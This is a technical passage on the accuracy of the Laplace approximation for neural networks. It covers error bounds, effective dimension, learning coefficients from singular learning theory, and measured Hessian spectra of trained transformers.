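As the first section explained, each direction adds T/2 to the average rise in loss, whatever its curvature. With d weights the average rise is therefore

dT/2.

The rises in loss along separate directions are independent, so their total varies little relative to its average, with a standard deviation of T√(d/2). For a classifier with a million weights and a million training examples, T = 10⁻⁶, so the total rise averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Practically every sample from the Gaussian therefore has a loss about 0.5 above the minimum, even though the Gaussian's density is highest at the minimum.

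A rise of 0.5 means that the network's probability for the correct class falls by a factor of about 1.65 on a typical example. With ten weights and the same data, the rise would be 0.000005, and almost any loss would stay close to its quadratic approximation over so small a range. At 0.5, third and higher derivatives can easily matter, and noise experiments, discussed below, suggest that the loss rises exponentially away from the minimum. With a billion weights, the formula predicts a rise of 500, although a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

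An example shows how third derivatives do their damage. Let

L = ½x₁² + ½(1 + x₁)(x₂² + … + x_d²),

with x₁ kept above −½. The Hessian at the minimum is the identity matrix, so the approximation is a round Gaussian with variance T = 1/n in every direction. But the curvature in each of the other directions is 1 + x₁, which falls slightly when x₁ is negative. All d − 1 of them then have a little more room, and the gains multiply. Integrating over x₂, …, x_d leaves a density for x₁ proportional to

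exp(−nx₁²/2) × (1 + x₁)^(−(d−1)/2),

which peaks near x₁ = −(d − 1)/(2n). Measured in standard deviations of 1/√n, the peak has moved by (d − 1)/(2√n).

With a million data points, the peak shifts by half a standard deviation for 1,001 weights and by five standard deviations for 10,001. In the second case the Gaussian and the true distribution hardly overlap, even though the peak moves by only 0.005 and the loss typically rises by the same amount. With a million weights, the density increases all the way to the edge at x₁ = −½, so the samples leave the neighbourhood of the minimum.

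The Gaussian approximates the widths better than it approximates the distribution as a whole. With 10,001 weights, the true variance in every direction is only about half a percent larger than T/λ. An estimate of the narrowest width would therefore be nearly right, even though the Gaussian is in the wrong place.

### Error bounds for the Laplace approximation

Theorems on the accuracy of the approximation usually measure error by the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example, it is about 0.2 with 1,001 weights and 0.99 with 10,001.

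The simplest bound comes from Katsevich (2024), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*. It assumes that the loss, including any contribution from the prior, is convex and has a single global minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Let δ₃ be the fastest rate at which the curvature changes, relative to the curvature at the minimum, in the region where the quadratic rise is at most 36 times its typical value dT/2. If δ₃√(d/n) is at most 1/12, then

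TV ≤ δ₃ d/√(2n) + 3e^(−4d).

With 100 parameters, a million data points and δ₃ = 1, the bound is 0.07. For logistic regression (a standard classifier without hidden layers) with Gaussian inputs, the paper proves that δ₃ stays below a constant with high probability, however many parameters there are.

Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, bounds the error without assuming that the loss is convex. The bound requires that the loss has four continuous derivatives and a unique global minimum with a positive-definite Hessian (all eigenvalues positive), and that its growth away from the minimum is neither too slow nor too fast. The error is then a leading term, at most a constant times d/√n, plus a remainder of order d²/n. The leading term depends only on the second and third derivatives at the minimum.

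Surprisingly, the leading term grows only in proportion to d. A typical sample is about √d of the Gaussian's standard deviations from the minimum, so the cubic term could be as large as d^(3/2), and earlier proofs therefore required n to be much larger than d³. The cubic term reaches that size only when the sample lies in the direction where the third derivative is largest, which almost never happens with random samples. Katsevich computed the average square of the term exactly and found that it grows as d² rather than d³.

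The same paper proves that the condition n ≫ d² cannot in general be weakened. For an idealized logistic regression, in which the loss is averaged over all possible data, the total variation distance is at least a constant times d/√n. However, if the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, as in linear regression with Gaussian noise, the third derivatives vanish, and n ≫ d is enough under suitable conditions on the prior.

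The bound is weaker for other models, because the constant in front of d/√n can grow with d. For example, when estimating the probabilities of d + 1 categories from counts, the constant in the 2024 bound is one over the square root of the smallest probability. That probability is at most 1/(d + 1), so the constant is at least √(d + 1) and the bound requires n ≫ d³. Small curvatures also increase the constant, because it depends on the third derivative divided by the curvature to the power 3/2. A third derivative of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01 gives a ratio of 1,000.

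The Gaussian approximation is again more accurate for widths than for the full distribution. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, shows that the error in the covariance is of order d²/n, compared with d/√n for the full distribution, up to similar constants. The leading third-derivative term skews the distribution and shifts its mean but does not change its spread. At d/√n = 0.1, the full distribution can be off by about a tenth and the covariance by about a hundredth. Adding this term to the Gaussian corrects for the skew and reduces the error in the full distribution to order d²/n as well.

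None of these bounds is informative for a typical neural network. If there are more parameters than data points, d/√n is larger than √n, but the total variation distance never exceeds 1. For a million weights and a million examples, the 2024 bound is 707δ₃, which is 59 at the largest δ₃ its side condition allows, 1/12. These upper bounds do not prove that the Gaussian is bad, and the matching lower bound is for logistic regression, not for networks.

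Neural networks also violate the assumptions of a unique global minimum and a positive definite Hessian. Exchanging two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements and the global minimum is not unique. Studying each copy separately would not make the Hessian positive definite. If a network with one output and d > n parameters fits n examples exactly under squared error, its Hessian has rank at most n, so at least d − n directions are flat.

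When the number of data points n is much larger than the number of parameters d but not much larger than d², the distribution still concentrates around the minimum but a Gaussian no longer fits it. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) covers this range with corrections computed from higher derivatives at the minimum. The distribution is close to a Gaussian transformed by an explicit polynomial map. The error is of order d^(K+1)/n^K, and a larger K requires more derivatives. With 10,000 parameters and a million data points, d^(K+1)/n^K is 100 for K = 1, 1 for K = 2 and 0.01 for K = 3.

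The same corrections apply to the integral that defines a model's evidence. In the example with 10,001 weights, the quadratic formula underestimates this integral by a factor of about 290,000. The error in its natural logarithm is about 12.6, which is small next to the (d/2) ln n term of 69,000. Once d is comparable to n, the distribution generally stops concentrating near the minimum, and derivatives there no longer determine the integral.

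### Effective dimension

A more hopeful reply is that most parameters may not count. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ₀², the i-th direction adds less than T/2 to the loss of a typical sample, namely T/2 times λᵢ/(λᵢ + T/σ₀²). The fraction is almost 1 where the data determine the weight and almost 0 where the prior does. The sum of these fractions,

λ₁/(λ₁ + T/σ₀²) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + T/σ₀²),

is an effective dimension, and it replaces d in the formula dT/2. For the three-weight network with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, T = 0.01 and σ₀² = 1, it is about 2.5.

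*Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) proves an error bound of order √(p³/n), where p is this effective dimension, for log-likelihoods that are concave and smooth near the optimum. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound and can even be infinite. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) weakens the requirement from n ≫ p³ to n ≫ p², up to model-dependent constants. Its bound is a measure of the third derivatives multiplied by an effective dimension, and both depend on a matrix that the user can choose. A larger matrix reduces the derivative factor but raises the dimension, so the user can look for the matrix that gives the smallest bound. Two of the earlier bounds correspond to particular choices of the matrix.

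One worked example is recovering an unknown function from blurred, noisy measurements, as in medical imaging. The data's information about the k-th coefficient of the function falls as n/k^(2β), while the prior's precision grows as k^(2γ). With n = 1,000,000 and β = γ = 1, the data's information exceeds the prior's precision only for the first 31 coefficients, however many the model includes. Under mild conditions on β and γ, the error bound is a negative power of n and does not depend on the number of coefficients.

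Measured Hessians of trained networks also have many eigenvalues near zero, but this does not guarantee that the effective dimension is small enough for the number of examples. Suppose that 1,000 of a million eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest equal 10⁻⁹, with T = 10⁻⁶ and σ₀² = 1. The effective dimension is about 2,000, half of it from the tiny eigenvalues, and the typical rise in loss drops from 0.5 to 0.001. But the square of the effective dimension is four million, so even this network would need far more than its million examples.

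A small effective dimension also does not guarantee that the Gaussian is accurate. Consider again the loss ½(ab − 1)², whose minima form a curved valley, with 1,000 data points and a prior of variance 1. There are only two weights, so n is far larger than d². The Gaussian at the minimum near (1, 1) has a standard deviation of about 0.7 along the flat direction, or 1 with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Moving 0.7 along this direction leads to about (1.5, 0.5), where ab = 0.75 and the loss is 0.031. The posterior density there is about e³¹ times lower than at the minimum. The Gaussian fails because it extends along the valley's tangent, while the posterior follows the curve. More data make the mismatch worse, because the posterior narrows around the valley while the Gaussian's spread along the tangent stays the same.

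### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

As the term x₃⁴ in the previous section showed, a direction with zero curvature need not be completely flat. A comment under the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* illustrates this with a single weight w and the loss w^(2k). For every k above 1, the Hessian at the minimum is zero, so it cannot distinguish k = 2 from k = 5. The basin consists of the weights with |w| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)), and its size differs greatly between the two:

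| Loss | Hessian at the minimum | Half-length of the basin at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.032 | 1/4 |
| w¹⁰ | 0 | 0.25 | 1/10 |

The last column is the exponent with which the basin shrinks as the tolerance falls. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the general definition. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, weighted by the prior, which keeps infinitely long valleys finite. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then for small ε

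V(ε) ≈ c ε^Λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Most papers write the coefficient as λ, the letter that stands for a Hessian eigenvalue in the formulas above.

For a quadratic bowl with d positive curvatures, V shrinks as ε^(d/2), so Λ = d/2. The valley ab = 1 has Λ = ½, because the area of any stretch of it is proportional to √ε. Levine's example of a more complicated minimum is a²b² on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Its minima form a cross along the two axes, and the Hessian is zero at the centre. For small ε, the area of the basin is proportional to √ε ln(1/ε), so Λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the basin's area is 0.22, about 700 times that of the round bowl a² + b².

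The learning coefficient Λ also generalizes the formula dT/2 for the average rise in loss. Under a density proportional to exp(−w^(2k)/T), the average loss is exactly T/(2k), so a flatter direction, with larger k, adds less to the average. In general, the average rise at low temperature is ΛT to leading order.

This gives a way to measure Λ without a formula for the basin. One draws weights at the temperature (ln n)/n, a little above the Bayesian value, and divides the average rise in loss by the temperature. Keeping the samples near one solution gives that solution's local learning coefficient. In practice, researchers draw the samples using gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

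### What the coefficient leaves out

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, emphasize that smooth changes of coordinates do not alter the learning coefficient, in contrast to measures based on Hessian eigenvalues. A smooth change with a smooth inverse stretches small volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the exponent. For example, writing w as 10u makes every basin ten times shorter in u, but the basin still shrinks at the same rate as the loss threshold falls. The exponent can change if the inverse is not smooth, as with w = u³ at zero. The loss w² then becomes u⁶, and a uniform measure of volume in u would give an exponent of 1/6 instead of 1/2.

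The coefficient thus avoids the rescaling problem of Dinh and colleagues. The local coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the sharpness differs by a factor of 50. But it contains no information about the narrowest direction, because it describes how quickly a basin shrinks as the tolerance decreases, not how large the basin is at a given tolerance. A quadratic direction adds ½ whether its curvature is 0.01 or 10,000. The two minima in the previous section, with a million weights each, both have Λ = 500,000, although their volumes are vastly different.

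### Inequalities between Hessian rank and the learning coefficient

The number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, the rank r, limits the learning coefficient from both sides:

r/2 ≤ Λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Here Λ is the local coefficient at a minimum. After a suitable smooth change of coordinates, the loss near the minimum is a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − r coordinates and has no quadratic terms. The remainder cannot be negative near a minimum, which rules out cubic terms, so it starts at fourth order or later. Dropping the remainder enlarges the basin, whose volume then shrinks as ε^(r/2), giving the lower limit on Λ. Replacing the remainder with a large multiple of the fourth power of distance makes the basin too small, and each of the d − r directions then adds ¼ to the exponent, giving the upper limit.

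Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower limit at any local minimum of the generalization error, the expected loss on new data. Their proof mainly requires the loss on each example to be analytic in the data and the weights, which excludes rectifier networks because the rectifier has a kink at zero.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) quotes the upper limit as a known result for analytic functions at interior points of the parameter region, and sharpens it for networks with polynomial activations. In the sharper limit, d is the number of weights minus the number of symmetry directions, and r is the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to functions. For data with Gaussian noise, r equals the rank of the Hessian at an exact fit. The sharper limit requires that some setting of the model's weights generated the data, and that the architecture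 has not degenerated at the point considered.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, squares the result and multiplies it by b. It has two weights and one rescaling symmetry, and its loss has one non-zero curvature at a solution where neither weight is zero. There, the general limit is (2 + 1)/4 = ¾, while Graziani's is (1 + 1)/4 = ½, which is the exact value of the coefficient. If the target function is zero, the architecture degenerates, the theorem does not apply, and the coefficient is ¼.

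The two limits are far apart for large networks. With a million weights and a Hessian of rank 1,000, the learning coefficient could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. The upper value is about half of the 500,000 that the usual parameter count would give. The Hessian at the minimum cannot narrow the range further.

Formulas for particular architectures can give tighter upper limits on the local learning coefficient than the general one. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives such limits for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations. Each limit is r/2, where r is the rank of the Hessian, plus a term for the degenerate directions. One example is a network with one input, one output and four hidden units that use the S-shaped function tanh, trained on pure noise around zero. When all eight of its weights are zero, the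 rank is 0, the general upper limit is 2, and Kurumadani's is 1. With one input, the formula agrees with coefficients that earlier work had calculated exactly. With two or more inputs, it can exceed the true coefficient, as it does for some linear networks.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The learning coefficient is the central quantity in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose best weights do not form an isolated quadratic minimum. Levine sets out the main theorem. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. As n grows, it equals

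nSₙ + Λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability, where Sₙ is the average loss that the true distribution would have on the same data. In the Laplace approximation the second term is (d/2) ln n. The theorem assumes that some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly, that the model is analytic, that the weights lie in a bounded region where the prior is positive, and that a mild condition on the variance of the loss holds.

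By the same theorem, if one averages predictions over the whole posterior, their expected gap from the true distribution is Λ/n to leading order. For the four tanh units trained on noise, with 1,000 examples, this expected gap is 0.001, compared with 0.004 for an ordinary model with eight parameters.

As the number of examples n grows, the posterior also comes to favour more degenerate solutions. If two regions fit the truth equally well and their coefficients differ by 3, the posterior odds favouring the region with the smaller coefficient grow roughly as n³. The forum comment describes a trade-off between loss and degeneracy when the fits are unequal. If the region with the smaller coefficient has a loss 0.01 higher, the posterior favours it while 0.01n is less than 3 ln n, which holds up to about 2,300 examples. Beyond that, the posterior favours the region with the lower loss.

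These limits apply to a fixed model as n grows, so the bounded remainder may still be large. For an ordinary quadratic minimum, the remainder includes half the logarithm of the Hessian determinant. The remainders for the two minima above, each with a million weights, differ by about 3.45 million, while Λ ln n at a million examples is 6.9 million for both. Volume at a finite tolerance can therefore still determine which of two solutions with the same learning coefficient is favored.

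The theorem concerns the Bayesian posterior, not the weights that gradient descent reaches. Noisy training need not sample from the posterior, even on a quadratic loss (see the first section). Levine calls the connection between the posterior and training a central open question and proposes studying it first in deep linear networks, whose training has an exact solution in some cases. The loss of these networks falls in steps, with long pauses near saddles, and the conjecture is that a suitable version of the coefficient rises with each step. Defining that version is part of the problem, because at a saddle the volume of nearby weights with a loss no more than ε higher does not shrink to zero as ε does.

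Some evidence connects the local learning coefficient to how networks train and generalize. Levine reports that estimates of the coefficient jump at distinct moments in the training of relatively small networks, as new internal structure forms, but describes the validation as preliminary. Muta and Imaizumi prove a result that does not depend on Bayesian averaging. It concerns the set of loss functions produced by weights near a global minimum of the generalization error. At most (1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2Λ) of these functions are needed to approximate the rest to within τ, where C and ρ are constants and Λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller coefficient therefore means a simpler set of functions and a tighter limit on the gap between training and test loss. The result holds only for τ above ρ and for a learning method that ends up in that neighbourhood. It does not address whether gradient descent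 tends to reach neighbourhoods with small learning coefficients.

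## Measured Hessian spectra of trained networks

The previous sections took the Hessian's eigenvalues as given. How well a Gaussian describes a real minimum depends on how many of them are large, near zero or negative, which can only be found by measurement. Measuring them is difficult because the Hessian is so large. For a language model with 168 million weights, it has about 28 quadrillion entries and would take more than 100 petabytes to store.

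### Computing eigenvalues without storing the matrix

The methods in use need only the product Hv for a chosen vector v, not H itself. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One way to compute it, which *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) describes, is to take the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiate it with respect to the weights. The other is to compute the gradient at w + hv and w − hv, subtract the second from the first, and divide by 2h.

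Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used the difference method because it needs only two ordinary gradient computations, even for a model spread over many processors. If the step h is too small, dividing by 2h magnifies rounding errors, and if it is too large, the difference averages the curvature over a long segment. In a language model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues stood out for h between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

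In rectifier networks, Hessians computed by exact differentiation can miss part of the curvature of the expected loss. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) illustrates this with one weight, w. Let a rectifier receive x − w, where x has a standard normal distribution. Its average output is a smooth function of w, with a second derivative of about 0.40 at w = 0. But for any single x, the output as a function of w is two straight lines joined at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Averaging the second derivatives over any number of samples therefore gives zero.

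The simplest way to find the largest eigenvalue is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv, rescaled to unit length. Each round multiplies the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. With the curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 of the three-weight example and equal starting components, the steepest component is 10,000 times larger than the next after two rounds. If the two largest curvatures were 100 and 99, it would take about 460 rounds to gain a factor of 100. The estimated curvature would be between 99 and 100 long before that, so power iteration can give the narrowest width accurately while v is still a mixture of the two steepest directions. The eigenvalue it finds is the largest in absolute value, which may be negative.

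The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps the information from all of them. After m products it has m perpendicular vectors and a small m-by-m matrix that describes how H acts on their span. The eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate those of H, converging first at the two ends of the spectrum. If the starting vector is random, the algorithm can also estimate how many eigenvalues lie near each approximate one, a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. A random vector has, on average, the same share of its squared length along every eigenvector, so an approximate eigenvalue that accounts for one percent of the squared length represents about one percent of the eigenvalues.

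The algorithm's resolution depends on its depth m, the number of steps it runs. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that it can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps therefore reach about a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and 1,200 steps reach about a millionth. If the spectrum has large eigenvalues at both the positive and negative ends, the algorithm must resolve both ends before it gets to the middle, which roughly halves the effective depth.

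Rounding errors are the main practical problem when the algorithm runs for many steps. They gradually make the vectors lose their perpendicularity, and the algorithm then returns spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy fall after about 100 steps at every numerical precision they tried, so they stored all 1,200 vectors, about 750 gigabytes per network, and made each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In tests on matrices with known spectra, the estimated spectra closely matched the true ones far into the small eigenvalues, even with a single random starting vector.

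### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual

Suppose the network has one output f, and the loss on an example is ℓ(f). Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives

H = average of ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + average of ℓ′(f) ∇²f,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and ∇²f is its matrix of second derivatives. The first average is the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Its curvature in a direction v is the average of ℓ″(f)(∇f·v)², which is never negative if ℓ is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) are. The second average, the residual, has no such constraint. The slope ℓ′ is positive for some examples and negative for others, and the output may curve either way.

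A nonzero residual can give the Hessian a negative eigenvalue, as the loss ½(ab − 1)² illustrates. At its minima, where ab = 1, the residual is zero. At the nearby point (1.1, 1.1), the product is 1.21 and the loss is 0.022. The Gauss–Newton curvature there is 2.42 when a and b increase together and zero when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The residual adds 0.21 to the first and subtracts 0.21 from the second, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21. Moving from (1.1, 1.1) to (1.1 + t, 1.1 − t) for small nonzero t lowers the loss, because the product becomes 1.21 − t², which is closer to 1.

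With squared error, the residual vanishes as the fit becomes exact, because ℓ′ goes to zero, while ℓ″ stays at 1. With cross-entropy, both shrink: if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, ℓ′ is 0.01 in size and ℓ″ is 0.0099, and at 0.999 both are about ten times smaller. A good fit alone therefore doesn't make the residual small compared with G. However, *What's in a Tree?* (2026) points out that the residual vanishes when the model's probabilities equal the true ones for every input, because the errors on individual examples then average out.

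### Early measurements

Sagun and colleagues computed full spectra in 2017 for networks small enough to allow it, including one with about 5,000 weights. They found many eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones. They also trained a network to classify data drawn from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, with one class per cluster. The number of large eigenvalues roughly matched the number of classes, but the count depended on the cutoff for "large". For one rectifier network with ten classes, three ways of counting gave 10, 11 and 12. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, widening the hidden layers from 10 to 70 units left the large eigenvalues almost unchanged and added more small ones.

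They also found negative eigenvalues in networks trained well past the point where the loss stopped falling noticeably. These were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones, but they mean that training had not reached a local minimum.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, gave an explanation for why the number of large eigenvalues matches the number of classes. A classifier computes one score per class, and each score has its own gradient with respect to the weights. In their experiments, the gradients of the same score pointed in similar directions for different examples, while the gradients of different scores were nearly perpendicular. G adds up outer products of these gradients, so it has about one steep direction per class. Earlier studies had found that the spectrum of G alone resembles the large eigenvalues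 of H, and that the spectrum of the residual alone resembles the mass near zero. In random-matrix models, the large eigenvalues stay separate from the rest only while they are large compared with the spread of the rest.

### A transformer with 150 million parameters

Meterez and colleagues measured the most detailed spectra so far. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on three billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, with minibatches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. Each model had 150 million parameters, or 168 million with the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. At 10, 50 and 100 percent of training, they computed the spectra of both H and G with 1,200 Lanczos steps, using ten million tokens for each matrix-vector product. In a check, using 100 million tokens made no significant difference.

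Meterez and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Adam therefore takes its steps in rescaled coordinates, and its stability depends on the curvature in those coordinates. For this reason, they measured each matrix both before and after the rescaling. Rescaling by positive factors can't change how many eigenvalues are negative, but it can greatly change their sizes.

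At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head of large eigenvalues and a long tail, with the break at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. A language model classifies text by its next token, so this is again the pattern of one large eigenvalue per class, with thousands of classes instead of ten. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which computes the score for each token. The head was absent at batch size 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, whose gradient estimates in large batches are accurate enough for it to cancel the differences in curvature between tokens.

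In the tail, the eigenvalue of rank i fell roughly as a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

with α about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Going from rank 100,000 to rank one million thus divides the Gauss–Newton curvature by about 9 and the Hessian curvature by about 4.5. The directions become about 3 and 2.1 times wider. The shape of the tail was the same at every batch size and, most clearly for G, with or without Adam's rescaling. Its eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer in proportion to their number of weights. The error bands are wider for H than for G, because H has large eigenvalues at both ends, so the exponent 0.65 is the less certain of the two.

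The spectra barely changed between the middle and the end of training. Before Adam's rescaling, H and G agreed in the head at all three batch sizes, so G gives a good estimate of the narrowest width in ordinary weight units. This agreement supports the same authors' choice of G for the quadratic model they used to replay stretches of training.

After rescaling, the agreement in the head broke down at the largest batch size. Some of H's eigenvalues were negative, and the most negative were as large in magnitude as the most positive at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors of these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the weights that feed the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is hidden units that almost never respond to any input. The gradients of these units' weights are nearly always zero, so Adam's rescaling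 divides their curvature by a number close to zero. For example, a curvature of −0.0001 divided by 10⁻⁷ becomes −1,000, whereas a curvature of 1 divided by 0.01 becomes 100. The negative curvature is then ten times the size of the positive one, although the loss has not changed. Dinh and colleagues pointed out this dependence on coordinates, and here it arises in ordinary training.

Meterez and colleagues also started the Lanczos algorithm from the gradient instead of a random vector, to estimate how much of the remaining loss could be removed along each eigenvector. If the loss were exactly quadratic, moving to the minimum along the i-th eigenvector would reduce the loss by gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient's component in that direction. For the rescaled Gauss–Newton matrix at the end of training, this reduction fell only as i to the power −0.1 to −0.2, so the reduction at rank one million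 was about 60–80% of that at rank 100,000. Most of the loss that could still be removed under the quadratic model was therefore spread over millions of low-curvature directions.

Measurements on much larger models are much coarser. Granziol and Juarev applied ten Lanczos steps to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using 64-token passages from a collection of Wikipedia text, and found very large negative eigenvalues. They take these as a sign that the model has not memorized the text. The passages may differ from the data OpenAI last trained the model on, so there is little reason to expect the model to be at a minimum of the loss on them. Ten steps also reveal only the largest eigenvalues of either sign, and Granziol and Juarev call their plot only indicative.

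### How data and symmetry shape the spectrum

The earliest explanation for the many tiny eigenvalues was that having more weights than examples limits the rank of G. Arjevani objects that these eigenvalues remain when the examples far outnumber the weights, and even for the expected loss over all possible data. Recent explanations are based on the network's structure instead.

The symmetries that produce near-zero Hessian eigenvalues are exact in a linear network, which has no activation functions. Such a network with N inputs and C outputs computes a single N-by-C matrix, however many weights it has. Inserting an invertible matrix and then its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, so each such change gives a flat direction. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) constructs the flat eigenvectors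 and shows that N × C eigenvalues generally remain non-zero. For a network with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, that is 7,840 of 79,400 eigenvalues.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the non-zero eigenvalues. For two linear layers, squared error and inputs that vary equally in all directions, each eigenvalue is proportional to the sum of a squared singular value (a stretching factor) of one layer and a squared singular value of the other. The sharpness a² + b² of the two-weight example is the smallest case. For the network with 784 inputs, the correct count of non-zero eigenvalues is 7,840, but Singh and colleagues conclude that there can be at most 1,000. Their limit contradicts their own formula, because the sum can be positive when one of its two terms is zero.

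Their formula also connects sharpness to the labels. For a two-layer network with balanced layers (matched in their singular values), inputs of variance 1 and an exact fit to the labels, the sharpness is 2√α, where α is now the share of examples in the largest class. The sharpness is 0.63 with ten equally common classes and 1.41 when half the examples belong to one class, which makes the narrowest direction a third narrower. Sharpness still rose with α when Singh and colleagues dropped the balance condition and when they added a tanh activation function. The trend disappeared when they used the raw inputs, so for real data the geometry of the inputs may matter more than the labels.

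In networks with rectifiers, most of these symmetries are only approximate. Kühn and Rosenow gradually changed the activation from linear to a full rectifier and found that the formerly zero eigenvalues grew with the square of the change, so they stayed small. They then trained a network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after rescaling the inputs so that 100 directions had equal variance and the rest had much less. The linear theory predicts 100 × 9 = 900 steep directions here. The factor is nine rather than ten because adding the same number to all ten class scores changes nothing. Of the 900 leading eigenvectors, all but nine were almost perpendicular to the predicted flat directions, and those nine overlapped with them partially. With the original input variances, the transition from steep to flat directions was blurred, because directions in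 which the images hardly vary are also nearly flat.

A symmetry direction is exactly flat only where the gradient is zero. At (1.1, 1.1), for example, increasing a and decreasing b in the same proportion leaves the product unchanged, but the Hessian's curvature in that direction is −0.21. The Gauss–Newton curvature in that direction is zero, as it is at every point for a symmetry that preserves the network's function.

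Arjevani compares a network with a nearby, more symmetric setting, such as the same network without certain biases. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal, and returning to the original network splits them into clusters and isolated outliers. For data from k clusters, a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 outliers, which explains why the number of outliers matches the number of classes. Exact weight symmetries such as rescaling generally explain only a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues in the cases he studies, which is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's attribution of most of the tiny eigenvalues to approximate symmetries. In a regression problem with one output, Arjevani found that the number of outliers was proportional to the number of inputs, so it need not equal the number of outputs.

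### From a measured spectrum to a covariance

Because of these negative eigenvalues, the inverse Hessian of a trained network is often not a covariance matrix. Flatter solutions have the same problem. *Flatland* (2026) reports training runs with large steps that reached the smallest sharpness possible for those networks, and the Hessians at those solutions still had both positive and negative eigenvalues.

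One remedy is damping, the same addition of a constant to every eigenvalue that made the volumes finite. Here the constant must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, and the prior's contribution, T/σ₀², is usually too small. With 1,000 examples and a prior variance of 1, it is 0.001, which cannot offset −0.21. The other remedy is to replace H with G and add the prior's constant to that. At the point (1.1, 1.1), with T = 0.001, the results are:

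| Matrix | Curvature, a and b together | Curvature, a and b opposed | Variance, together | Variance, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 2.63 | −0.21 | 0.00038 | none |
| Hessian + 0.3 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 0.00034 | 0.011 |
| Gauss–Newton + 0.001 | 2.421 | 0.001 | 0.00041 | 1 |

The narrowest variance differs by about a fifth between the two remedies, while the widest differs by a factor of 90. A measured smallest covariance eigenvalue therefore depends fairly little on the choice of remedy, but the widest directions, and with them the volume, mostly reflect that choice. The Lanczos spectra are of little help here because Meterez and colleagues compared the tails only up to rank ten million, about six percent of the weights.

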